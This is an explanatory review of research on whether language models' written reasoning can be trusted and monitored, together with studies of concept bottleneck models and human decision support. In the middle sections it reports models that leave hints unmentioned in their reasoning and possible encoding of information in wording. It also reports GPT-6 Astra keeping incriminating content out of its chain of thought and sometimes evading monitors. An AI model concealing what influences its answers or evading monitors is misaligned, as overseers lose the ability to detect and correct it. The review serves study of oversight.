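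In one question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model wrote that 0.24 × 0.3 is 7.2% and chose that option. Its answer may have depended on the calculation, or it may have been set to choose 7.2% anyway, which Lanham and colleagues call post-hoc reasoning.

In their first test for post-hoc reasoning, they cut the text off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and asked the model for an answer each time. If the answer is the same however much they cut, the missing sentences did not affect it. They plotted how often the answer matched the original against the share of the text that remained, and measured the area over this curve (AOC). For example, if 40% of answers match with no reasoning, 70% with half of it and 100% with all of it, the AOC is 0.30. An AOC of 0 means the text never affects the answer.

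The second test inserts a mistake. Another model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the original model continued from there. In the television example, the error turned 24% into 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. (Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picks the closest option in such cases, but 7.2% was slightly closer.)

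| Question set | AOC, text cut short | AOC, mistake inserted | Accuracy gain from reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
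| ARC Challenge (school science, harder) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science, easier) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the three science sets at the bottom of the table. The model could answer most of the science questions without any reasoning (96% on ARC Easy), so it had little need for the written steps.

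Written reasoning can affect a model's answers without making them more accurate. Answers depended on the reasoning more on LogiQA than on any other dataset except AQuA, yet reasoning hardly improved accuracy on LogiQA. On HellaSwag, it made the model less accurate.

When a mistake is inserted into a model's written reasoning, an unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. The model may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the error and corrected it in the sentences that followed. Lanham and colleagues also estimated that at least 80% of the inserted mistakes were plausible, which leaves up to 20% that were not. The test may therefore underestimate how much the answer depends on the text.

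The third edit replaces the reasoning with a row of dots, to test whether reasoning helps only because it makes the text longer. A language model does a round of computation for every token, the unit of text it reads and writes, so a longer text gives it more computation before it answers. With the dots, accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets and fell slightly on two. This rules out an effect of length alone, but a model may still do useful computation that its text doesn't describe while it writes meaningful sentences.

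The fourth edit, paraphrasing, tests for a counterpart of leakage: a model might encode information in its choice of words or punctuation, much as the decimals of a concept score can encode the species. A second model, which did not see the question, reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model wrote the rest. Accuracy stayed nearly the same for almost all question sets, so the gain from reasoning probably did not depend on information encoded in the wording. The researchers reworded only the beginning because the last sentences usually state the answer, which the model would have repeated.

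Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, reasoning affected the answers less for larger models and for easier sums. They conclude that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

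Intervenability requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, and the four edits show whether it does. None of them corrects an error that the model made, so they don't show whether a person who fixes a mistake gets a better answer.

### The same edits on newer models

In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated all four edits in eight languages on open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the drop in the probability of the original answer, so they could detect an effect even when the answer stayed the same. To insert a mistake, they replaced only one word with its opposite.

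On knowledge questions, this one word shifted the probability for 4% of the answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, which has far less training text. Resck and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its reasoning when it cannot recall the answer. This would also explain Lanham and colleagues' results on easy questions. In mathematics and logic, where a model has to work out the answer in any language, the mistakes had about the same effect whether the language had a lot of training text or a little.

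Two details weaken the comparison. The share of usable responses fell from 97% in English to 35% in Yoruba, so the Yoruba figures cover only a selected minority of responses. If low confidence made models rely on their reasoning, less confident answers within each language should also depend on it more, but they did not. The paraphrases were also too loose to test for a hidden code. They changed the answer twice as often as the inserted mistakes did, and Resck and colleagues treat them as another way of corrupting the text.

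Editing tests can also overstate the importance of the reasoning, because the model may be copying an answer stated at the end. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, used school mathematics problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. Garcia then removed only the answer line from the same solutions, and corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points. This shows that the model had mostly been copying the stated answer when that line was present.

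Garcia confirmed this with solutions in which every step was right but the last line gave a wrong answer. Models with 7 billion parameters almost never answered correctly. A 14-billion model followed the wrong line in 30% of cases and a 32-billion model in about 1%, so the problem may be small for the largest models. He recommends that researchers check how well the model does without written reasoning, note where the reasoning states the answer, and corrupt each part of it in turn.

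This problem also affects the cutting test. The test removes the last sentence first, and that sentence usually states the answer, so some of the answers in Lanham and colleagues' experiment may have changed because the stated answer was gone. Low AOC values are less open to this objection, because in those cases the model gave the same answer even without the final line. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) may have the same problem. It corrupts single steps, examines the model's internal states, and reports a "reasoning horizon" where a step's influence peaks. One of its three tasks uses the same school mathematics problems, so it would be worth checking whether the peak is where the answer appears.

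Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, often recover from edits to that reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), inserting a false fact made the reasoning 45% to 83% longer, depending on where it was inserted. The models often recovered after expressing doubt. Paraphrasing tended to remove these expressions of doubt, and accuracy fell. The model may need an ordinary phrase such as "wait, let me check" to start looking for errors, so a drop in accuracy after paraphrasing doesn't prove that the original wording encoded hidden information.

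### Does the model mention the hint?

Unlike editing tests, which measure how changes to the written reasoning affect the answer, hint tests are used to check whether the reasoning mentions something known to influence the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 by giving models either examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards those the hints suggested, but their written reasoning gave other reasons and did not mention the hints.

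Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar test to reasoning models in 2025. They asked each question with and without a hint, and kept the cases in which the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were longer on average than those that did. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, had increased the use of hints, the models acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

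Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of hints that models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and differed more by model family and training method than by size. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) had found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than other models do.

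These percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for some hints the classifiers agreed little more than they would by chance. The higher figures in his study are therefore weak evidence that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints since Anthropic's test.

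A keyword count also found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence but suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

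### Why dependence does not imply completeness

A chain of thought can pass every editing test and still leave out the main influence on the answer. Suppose the television question comes with a note that suggests 15.6%, and the model writes a faulty calculation that ends in 15.6%. Cutting or correcting the calculation changes the answer, so the answer depends on the text. But the note led the model to write that calculation, and the text never mentions the note. A reader would see an arithmetic error and would not expect a note suggesting 24% to change the answer.

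The bird classifiers had the same weakness. Their score for a tail concept affected the predicted species, but was often based on the bird's head. In both cases, editing the explanation can show whether it affects the output, but not where it came from.

Resck and colleagues observe that written reasoning can determine a model's answer without mentioning a hint the model was given, so the findings of two multilingual studies are compatible. In one, which used mathematics problems in 11 languages, cutting or corrupting the reasoning clearly affected the answers, especially outside English. In the other, models failed to mention misleading hints in nearly all cases.

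Researchers disagree about whether such a text is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) takes cases that fail the hint test and replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, it counts the reasoning as faithful, because the model used it. This is a fair objection to treating every unmentioned hint as proof that the reasoning didn't affect the answer. But by this standard, the faulty calculation in the television example is faithful, although it hides the fact a reader would most want to know. It seems better to report the results of the two tests separately.

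### Monitorability

For some purposes, written reasoning can be useful without being a complete explanation. A developer who wants to catch misconduct, for example, only needs the reasoning to reveal that misconduct. Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor, usually another language model, can detect such behavior from the information it is given.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in late 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed measuring monitorability with three kinds of test. An intervention test changes the input, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the outcome. A process test uses tasks with a few known solution methods, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to identify a feature of the result, such as whether the model cheated. They found that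 most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time had not materially reduced monitorability.

Their metric, g-mean², is in its simplest form

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity,

as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it. Sensitivity is the share of relevant cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 scores 0.72. One that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but no specificity, and scores 0.

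Intervention tests need an extra step because a hint can be present without having caused the answer. Suppose a model chooses an option in 30 of 100 runs without a hint and in 70 of 100 runs with one. The hint probably changed the answer in about 40 of those 70 runs, and the model would have chosen the option anyway in the other 30. The monitor should be able to identify the 40, but nobody knows which runs they are. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) states formally that the target depends on what the same run would have produced without the hint, while the score uses only observed outcomes.

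A rival score, from a benchmark called MonitorBench, deals with this by comparing totals. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives it as

monitorability score = min(share flagged / R, 1),

where the share flagged covers runs in which the hint was present and the model chose the hinted option, and R is the minimum share of those runs that the hint explains. In the example, R is 40/70. A monitor that flags 30 of the 70 scores 0.75, whether or not those 30 are among the runs that the hint changed. The formula also has no term for false alarms, so a monitor that flags every run gets a perfect 1, where g-mean² would give it 0. Scores from the two measures are not comparable.

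*Monitorability as a Free Gift* tests separately whether the answer depends on the text, because a high score on either measure doesn't show that it does. This test checks that the monitor is detecting real reasoning. Both scores also depend on how good the monitor is, and a weak monitor can make informative reasoning look opaque.

Another useful test compares a monitor that reads the reasoning with one given only the model's actions. If they perform equally well, access to the reasoning adds nothing for that task. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish the difference in performance along with the monitor's detection rate. Several developers already disclose such figures, but without a standard benchmark, outsiders can't easily compare models from different developers.

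### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

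OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions. Its other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides its reasoning in a code within ordinary text. But the instructions don't explain the whole decline. According to the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard tests, including in conditions where nobody encouraged the model to evade a monitor.

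Shorter reasoning can't fully explain the change either. Short reasoning is generally harder to monitor, so a model that merely wrote less would score lower overall, but not when compared with outputs of the same length. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's finding that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths".

The decline means a monitor can learn less from the text. It doesn't show whether Astra's answers depend less on the text. Finding that out would require tests that edit the text. OpenAI says that preserving monitorability remains a central goal of its research, but that developers also need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

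Future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's looped design, in which the model runs its internal layers repeatedly. Several experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method further, until AI models' reasoning became completely opaque to people.

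### Language models with a concept layer

Another approach gives the language model named concepts that a person can set directly. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model that classifies text and another that generates it.

The classifier is close to an ordinary CBM. ChatGPT proposes between 208 and 476 concepts for each dataset, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. Another model scores how well each concept fits each text, and the concept layer learns to reproduce these scores. A linear head then predicts the label. The user can remove a concept's influence by switching off its unit in the layer or deleting its weights in the head. Sun and colleagues call this unlearning.

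When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced", 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 2,162 of those reviews, or 79%, as complaining about high prices. The edit had roughly the intended effect, but it also changed the predictions for 564 reviews in which that model detected no clear complaint about prices.

A step in training may explain some of these errors. Before the concept layer learns its scores, the method sets a concept's score to zero in every text whose label doesn't match the class ChatGPT proposed the concept for. If "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, a positive review that mentions high prices gets a zero. This raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average, but it also trains the "overpriced" unit to respond to negative reviews in general. To check what they call faithfulness, the researchers asked crowdworkers whether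 concepts matched the texts that activated them, which tests whether the concepts' names fit. They also asked which of two models gave the better explanation, which mainly measures how convincing an explanation is.

The text-writing version predicts one token after another, and a short concept list could never hold everything this requires. It therefore has a residual, a layer of unnamed units beside the concept layer. The score for each possible next token is a weighted sum of both:

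token scores = W_c·c + W_u·u + b.

Here c contains the concept activations and u contains the unnamed ones, W_c and W_u are their weights, and b is a constant for each token. Raising the activation for "sport" raises the score of every token with a positive weight on that concept.

The residual's unnamed units might also encode "sport", which would weaken the effect. During training, a second classifier therefore learns to predict the concepts from these units, while the units learn to keep its predictions near chance. Because the classifier is linear, the units may still contain information that only a more flexible classifier could detect.

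Sun and colleagues tested manual control by setting one concept to 100 and all others to 0, then having the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt. A separately trained classifier checked whether each text belonged to the intended class, and the steerability score is the share of texts that did. If changing the concepts had no effect, the average score across all classes would be one divided by the number of classes, which is the value in the last column.

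| Dataset | Steerability with the extra training | Without it | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews, 2 classes) | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Yelp (business reviews, 2 classes) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| AG News (news topics, 4 classes) | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics, 14 classes) | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

The extra training makes the concepts more effective for steering the model. Without it, steerability is close to chance on SST2 but two to three times chance on AG News and DBpedia, so Sun and colleagues' statement that it is close to random holds only for SST2.

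Control may make text somewhat less fluent. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when another language model can predict the text more easily. On Yelp, it was 13.03 for the concept model and 6.62 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. They consider such differences harmless because the perplexity of broken text can reach about 500.

Steerability differs from the intervenability of a bird classifier because setting "sport" to 100 changes the topic rather than correcting a mistake. The score measures whether the text follows the setting, not whether the text is better. The concepts are also broad labels for a whole text, such as its topic or tone. A person could use them to make a model write about sport, but not to fix one faulty step in an argument, which they could at least try to do with a chain of thought.

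Sun and colleagues' chatbot is closer to practical use. Two of its concepts indicate whether a user's request is harmless or harmful, and two others control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. It classified 99.96% of the test requests correctly, and its replies matched the manual setting in 91.4% of cases. Detection is therefore more reliable than control, and an operator who sets the reply to "harmless" would still have to check what the chatbot writes.

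## Do people decide better with a model they can correct?

Most of the evidence that corrections help comes from simulations that use true labels in place of a person's corrections. Such simulations are still common in medical research. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), on cancer imaging, replaces every wrong concept prediction with its true label. The AUROC of the diagnosis then rises by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.011 for masses. The paper leaves tests with radiologists to future work.

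A real user has to notice which concepts the model got wrong, and may enter wrong values when correcting them. The user also makes the final decision, so a corrected prediction helps only if it is right and the user accepts it.

### Four levels of support

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies with 705 participants and 6,959 usable classifications. In Study 1, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In Study 2, they decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items and received no feedback.

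Participants were split into four groups. The first had no model. The second saw only the label a CBM predicted. The third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected. The fourth saw the same information as the third and could click on any concept to switch it on or off, after which the model recomputed its label.

Three concepts pointed to each answer. For the birds, a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides suggested Le Conte's sparrow, while a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest suggested the Savannah sparrow. The signs of fraud in an email were time pressure, an attachment to open and a warning about a problem. Because CUB's labels are noisy, the researchers used only photographs in which all the relevant parts of the bird were visible.

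The screen showed only whether the model had detected each concept, but the task head also used the strength of each detection. The same list of concepts could therefore lead to different labels, as the instructions warned. Even with six concepts and a linear head, participants couldn't always work out the model's prediction from what they saw.

The model was right on eight of each person's ten items, so anyone who copied its answers would have scored 80%. This is close to the model's normal accuracy on the sparrows (81.4%) but below its accuracy on the emails (92.3%).

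### What the concepts added

| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, when the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Concepts shown | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Concepts editable | 83% | 83% | 89% |

On the emails, all three groups with a model did significantly better than the group without one, and did not differ significantly from each other. The one clear advantage of concepts was on emails the model misclassified, where people who saw the concepts but couldn't edit them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047).

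On the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without a model. But neither differed significantly from the label-only group (p = 1 and p = 0.637), so this doesn't establish that concepts are better than a label alone.

The gains on sparrows came from photographs that the model had classified correctly. When the model was wrong, people who could edit its concepts were right 60% of the time. The overall figures imply about 69% for people without a model, 55% for those who saw only its label and 50% for those who saw concepts they couldn't edit. These differences are not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but they suggest that a wrong prediction misled some people even when they could see the concepts behind it, much as inflated prices did in the apartment-price experiments.

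The highest overall score, 83%, is only slightly above the 80% that anyone would have scored by copying the model. Bogani and colleagues compared the groups with each other, so their tests don't show whether this small advantage over the model is reliable.

Some of the benefit of concepts may come from what participants learned in the instructions. All participants in the bird study saw three example photographs of each species, and the two concept groups also read a description of each feature and learned which species it suggested. Testing a group with the same descriptions but no model would show how much of the benefit came from the instructions.

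Exclusions may have distorted the bird results in the other direction. Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of 551 people, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 had no model and only nine could edit the model's concepts. If the remaining people without a model were unusually attentive, the study understates how much support helps. After the first 400 people, they also stopped assigning conditions at random in order to balance the groups, but they found the same results when they analysed only those 400.

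### Whether editing helped

Comparing the two groups that saw concepts shows the effect of editing most clearly, since only one group could make changes. Both groups were 83% accurate on the emails, and they were 82% and 83% accurate on the sparrows. Neither study found a significant difference (p = 1 in both). The paper's summary still gives particular credit to the interactive component, mostly because of the results among people who used it.

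Those people generally edited the right concepts. In the bird study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had right. On the emails, where the presence of a concept is more a matter of opinion, the figures were 22% and 9%. In both studies they left most errors uncorrected, so the partial corrections discussed earlier are probably typical of real use.

About a third of the participants who could edit never did (31 of 87 and 30 of 86). When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the analysis of the bird study, the editable group's accuracy rose to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049).

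This comparison has a self-selection problem. People who try out the controls may be more motivated, and might have done better under any condition. The label-only group had no controls to ignore, so its less motivated members could not be excluded in the same way. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement on the emails.

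Their supplementary tables weaken this reply. On the sparrows, the odds of a correct answer were 1.98 times as high in the editable group as among people without a model, and the exclusion raised this ratio to 2.69, an increase of 36%. On the emails, the exclusion raised the ratio from 1.65 to 2.04, an increase of 24%. Editing an email's concepts had no detectable benefit, so the 24% may be roughly what selection alone produces.

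Judging by the reported averages, people who could edit but never did classified about 77% of the sparrows correctly, compared with 82% for the group that couldn't edit. Both groups saw the same concepts, so they should have scored about the same unless the people who chose not to edit differed from the rest. With only 30 non-editors, the gap could be chance, but it is what one would expect if less careful people ignored the controls.

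A comparison within the editable group provides better evidence that editing helps. Participants were right on 88% of the birds where they changed a concept and 79% of the others (p < 0.001). The difference remained among people who edited at least once, so it can't be due entirely to the non-editors. But people may have examined the birds they edited more closely, which could also explain the difference. Letting each person edit on only a random half of the photographs would remove this problem.

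In the original random groups, people who could edit the concepts did one point better than those who could only look at them. If the option to edit helped only the 65% who used it, they gained roughly 1.5 points. Rounding alone could make this anything from zero to three points, and the statistical uncertainty is larger. Even after the exclusion, the editable group was not significantly better than the group that could only look (p = 0.710).

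### Corrections by people and by simulation

In the bird study, people with the model's six concepts and task head reached 83% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for the model on its own. A simulation would have predicted a much larger benefit. When the task head received the true values of all six concepts, it classified all 59 test sparrows correctly. This is not surprising, because the researchers had chosen concepts that differ between the two species.

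Corrections could do little to improve accuracy on the emails, because the model was right on 92.3% of the test emails without them and the task head reached only 93% with the true concept values. Bogani and colleagues suggest that CBMs help when people find the task difficult but can easily identify the concepts, which describes the sparrows better than the emails. But perfect corrections could also have improved accuracy more in the sparrow study, and this may be enough to explain why editing seemed to help only there.

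*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier pair of studies, also found that people's corrections had less effect than simulated ones. Twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images as melanoma or a harmless growth. They could adjust 22 concepts with sliders, and half the participants also saw saliency maps. Seven of the twelve made 93 changes in total, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis.

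These changes mostly maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but the model's diagnoses generally did not improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the dermatologists rely on different concepts. They may be right, but the skin data could also explain the result. Shin and colleagues had found that even true concept values made some models worse on SkinCon, the source of these images.

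The dermatologists were right 78.6% of the time when they used the sliders and 78.0% when they did not. The model was right on 70% of the images. Since nobody worked without the model, the study can't show whether it helped them.

The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played Blackjack with advice from a model. They were split into eight groups of 13. Half used a model that recommended the best move 98.9% of the time, and half used one that did so 81.3% of the time. Within each half, one group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw concepts such as the total of the player's cards, a third could edit the concepts, and a fourth could edit them and see saliency maps.

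Players who saw concepts chose the best move more often than those who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.042, one-tailed). Players who edited the concepts did not do significantly better than those who could have but didn't (p = 0.195). With the less accurate model and no saliency maps, editors were right 84.3% of the time and non-editors 75.7%, but the two groups together had only 13 people. The accurate model was much better than the people it advised, who scored between 83% and 91%, so they would have done best by copying it.

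Only 23 of the 52 players who could edit did so. About two thirds of their changes were not simple corrections, because they set a slider to an intermediate value or moved the same slider repeatedly. Furby and colleagues interpret these changes as attempts to find out how the model responds. Such experiments may help someone understand the model, but a test that simulates only corrections leaves them out. Bogani and colleagues object that intermediate values make little sense for yes/no concepts and may have confused people, so they used on/off buttons in their own studies.

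Two other studies that Furby and colleagues review suggest that the benefit depends on what the user knows. In one, people could tell an image classifier where to look, though few people know more than a classifier about an unfamiliar bird. They scored 72.7%, compared with 73.6% for people who received fixed predictions. In the other, users of a document recommender could edit the concepts in their profile. Users know their own interests better than any model does, and the recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate.

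### Confidence and trust

Being able to edit concepts made little difference to people's confidence. On the emails, confidence did not differ between the four groups. On the sparrows, median confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 was 4 for people who could edit concepts and 3 for people without a model (p = 0.025). No other pair of groups differed significantly.

Bogani and colleagues measured trust with an eight-item questionnaire and found no significant differences between groups in either study. When they excluded people who had made no edits, the groups differed on one item. Editors agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice, with medians of 3.5 versus 4 on the emails and 4 versus 5 on the sparrows. Using the controls may have shown editors the model's weaknesses, but self-selection is a problem here too, since careful people may be both more likely to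 edit and more sceptical.

An exploratory analysis measured trust by how often people accepted the model's label, across all photographs on which the model had named the right sparrow. It tested whether acceptance fell as the model detected more concepts wrongly (between none and two per photograph). Among people who could not edit the concepts, each wrong concept lowered the odds of accepting the correct label by about 28%, while people who could edit them showed no such drop. The two trends differed significantly (p = 0.042), but neither was significant by itself. If the effect is real, visible mistakes in the concepts can lead people to reject a correct prediction, and being able to fix those mistakes may prevent this.

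*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes the trust people report from the trust they demonstrate, for example by letting a system do a task they could do themselves. Furby and colleagues used a third measure, how often a person's answer matched the model's. Agreement is a poor measure of reliance, because two experts working independently will also often agree.

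In the blackjack study, players agreed with the model's first recommendation about as often when they had edited concepts (76.7%) as when they had not (77.1%). But the study's measure counted a match with any recommendation the model had displayed, including those after an edit, which raised agreement with editing to 86.7%. By this measure, someone who moved the sliders until the model recommended the move they already wanted would appear to trust it more.

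The dermatologists initially agreed with the model's diagnosis on 65.6% of the images where they edited concepts and 81.8% of those where they did not. Furby and colleagues think editing brought trust closer to the model's accuracy of 70%. It seems at least as likely that the dermatologists edited the concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

### How many concepts people can use

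Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts because longer lists are hard to use. They cite *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which tested lists of different lengths on 125 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants marked which concepts they could see in a photograph of a scene. They then saw a score for each of four classes, calculated from their answers, and guessed which class the model had predicted. A comparison group saw example images for each class instead of concepts.

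| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The researchers chose photographs for which the true concepts produced the same answer as the model. Anyone who marked every concept correctly would therefore have predicted the model's output each time, so the errors in the last column come from concepts that people marked wrongly. Even with the shortest list, participants missed more than a quarter of the concepts present, whereas simulated corrections assume that the user misses none.

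When asked how many concepts they preferred, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32. That limit is partly a matter of taste, because their data show no number at which people suddenly stop coping. Recognition had already dropped between 8 and 16 concepts, and they did not test it with more than 32, although the usual bird models have 112.

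Short lists of concepts don't suit every task. Six concepts were enough to tell apart two kinds of sparrow that the researchers had picked for the purpose, but Bogani and colleagues note that tasks with more classes usually need more concepts. For those tasks, they suggest showing people only a selected subset.

### Machine judges of explanations

Studies with hundreds of participants are expensive, and few developers run them for each new model. Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026), in *CBX-Bench*, propose using a panel of five multimodal language models, which can process both images and text, to judge explanations automatically. Each judge receives the image, its true class, the CBM's prediction and the five concepts that contributed most to it. It then rates the explanation from 1 to 9. The final score is

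q = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ − 5) / 40,

which runs from 0 to 1. Ratings of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, for example, add up to 30 and give 0.625. The method needs no concept labels, so it can compare models with entirely different concept lists.

To check the panel, the researchers collected 2,700 judgments from people, mostly students, on three CBMs' explanations for 300 photographs of birds, objects and scenes. For each pair of explanations, three people chose the more useful one or called them equally good or equally bad. All three agreed on only 31.4% of the 900 pairs, and 12.1% had no majority.

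Where people preferred one explanation, the panel's scores matched their preference 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings. With ties included, the panel matched people's judgments 56.9% of the time, compared with 34.9% by chance, and the best single judge did slightly better, at 57.5%. Karadag and colleagues used the same human data to choose the scoring scale and the method of combining judges, so the panel's figures may be slightly too high. Two other scales they tried gave 67.3% instead of 70.7%.

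They also report 83.3% agreement where the human judges were unanimous. The percentages for the three sets of photographs suggest that this figure is based on about 24 comparisons from eight images, which is too few to show much.

Rating each explanation separately avoids machine judges' known sensitivity to the order of options. When the researchers instead asked a judge which of two explanations was better, swapping the order changed the answer in 17% to 33% of cases, depending on the judge.

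The resulting rankings differ from those based on accuracy. On general photographs, the most accurate model (84.1%) had the lowest explanation score (0.37). The highest score, 0.74, went to CaBM, which writes a caption for an image and then classifies the caption. Three of the CBX-Bench researchers also developed CaBM, and the human judges' comparisons did not include it. Its lead therefore depends on the panel sharing people's preferences for this type of explanation, which nobody checked.

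Even if the machine judges agreed perfectly with people, their rankings would show only which explanations people prefer. The human judges saw the correct class and had no decision to make, so the study couldn't measure whether an explanation would have helped them find the answer. It measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. The machine judges' instructions mention faithfulness, but they tell the judges to assess only whether the concept weights seem plausible. The judges couldn't check faithfulness anyway, because they have no access to the model. Karadag and colleagues say that a high rank does not prove an explanation is faithful.

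Opinions about explanations can also be a poor guide to how useful they are. In Furby and colleagues' Blackjack study, people who used the accurate model without explanations rated explanation quality at 0.74 out of 1, as high as some groups that could edit concepts. In the sparrow study, the people who edited concepts were the most accurate, but they rated the model lower on one item than people who saw only its label.

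The conflict is greatest when a prediction is wrong. Under the panel's instructions, an explanation scores well if it justifies the predicted class, whether or not that class is correct. But someone deciding between two sparrows needs the explanation of a wrong prediction to look unconvincing, so that they reject the prediction. Karadag and colleagues could test how much this matters by giving high-scoring and low-scoring explanations to people who don't know the answer and comparing how often they decide correctly with each.
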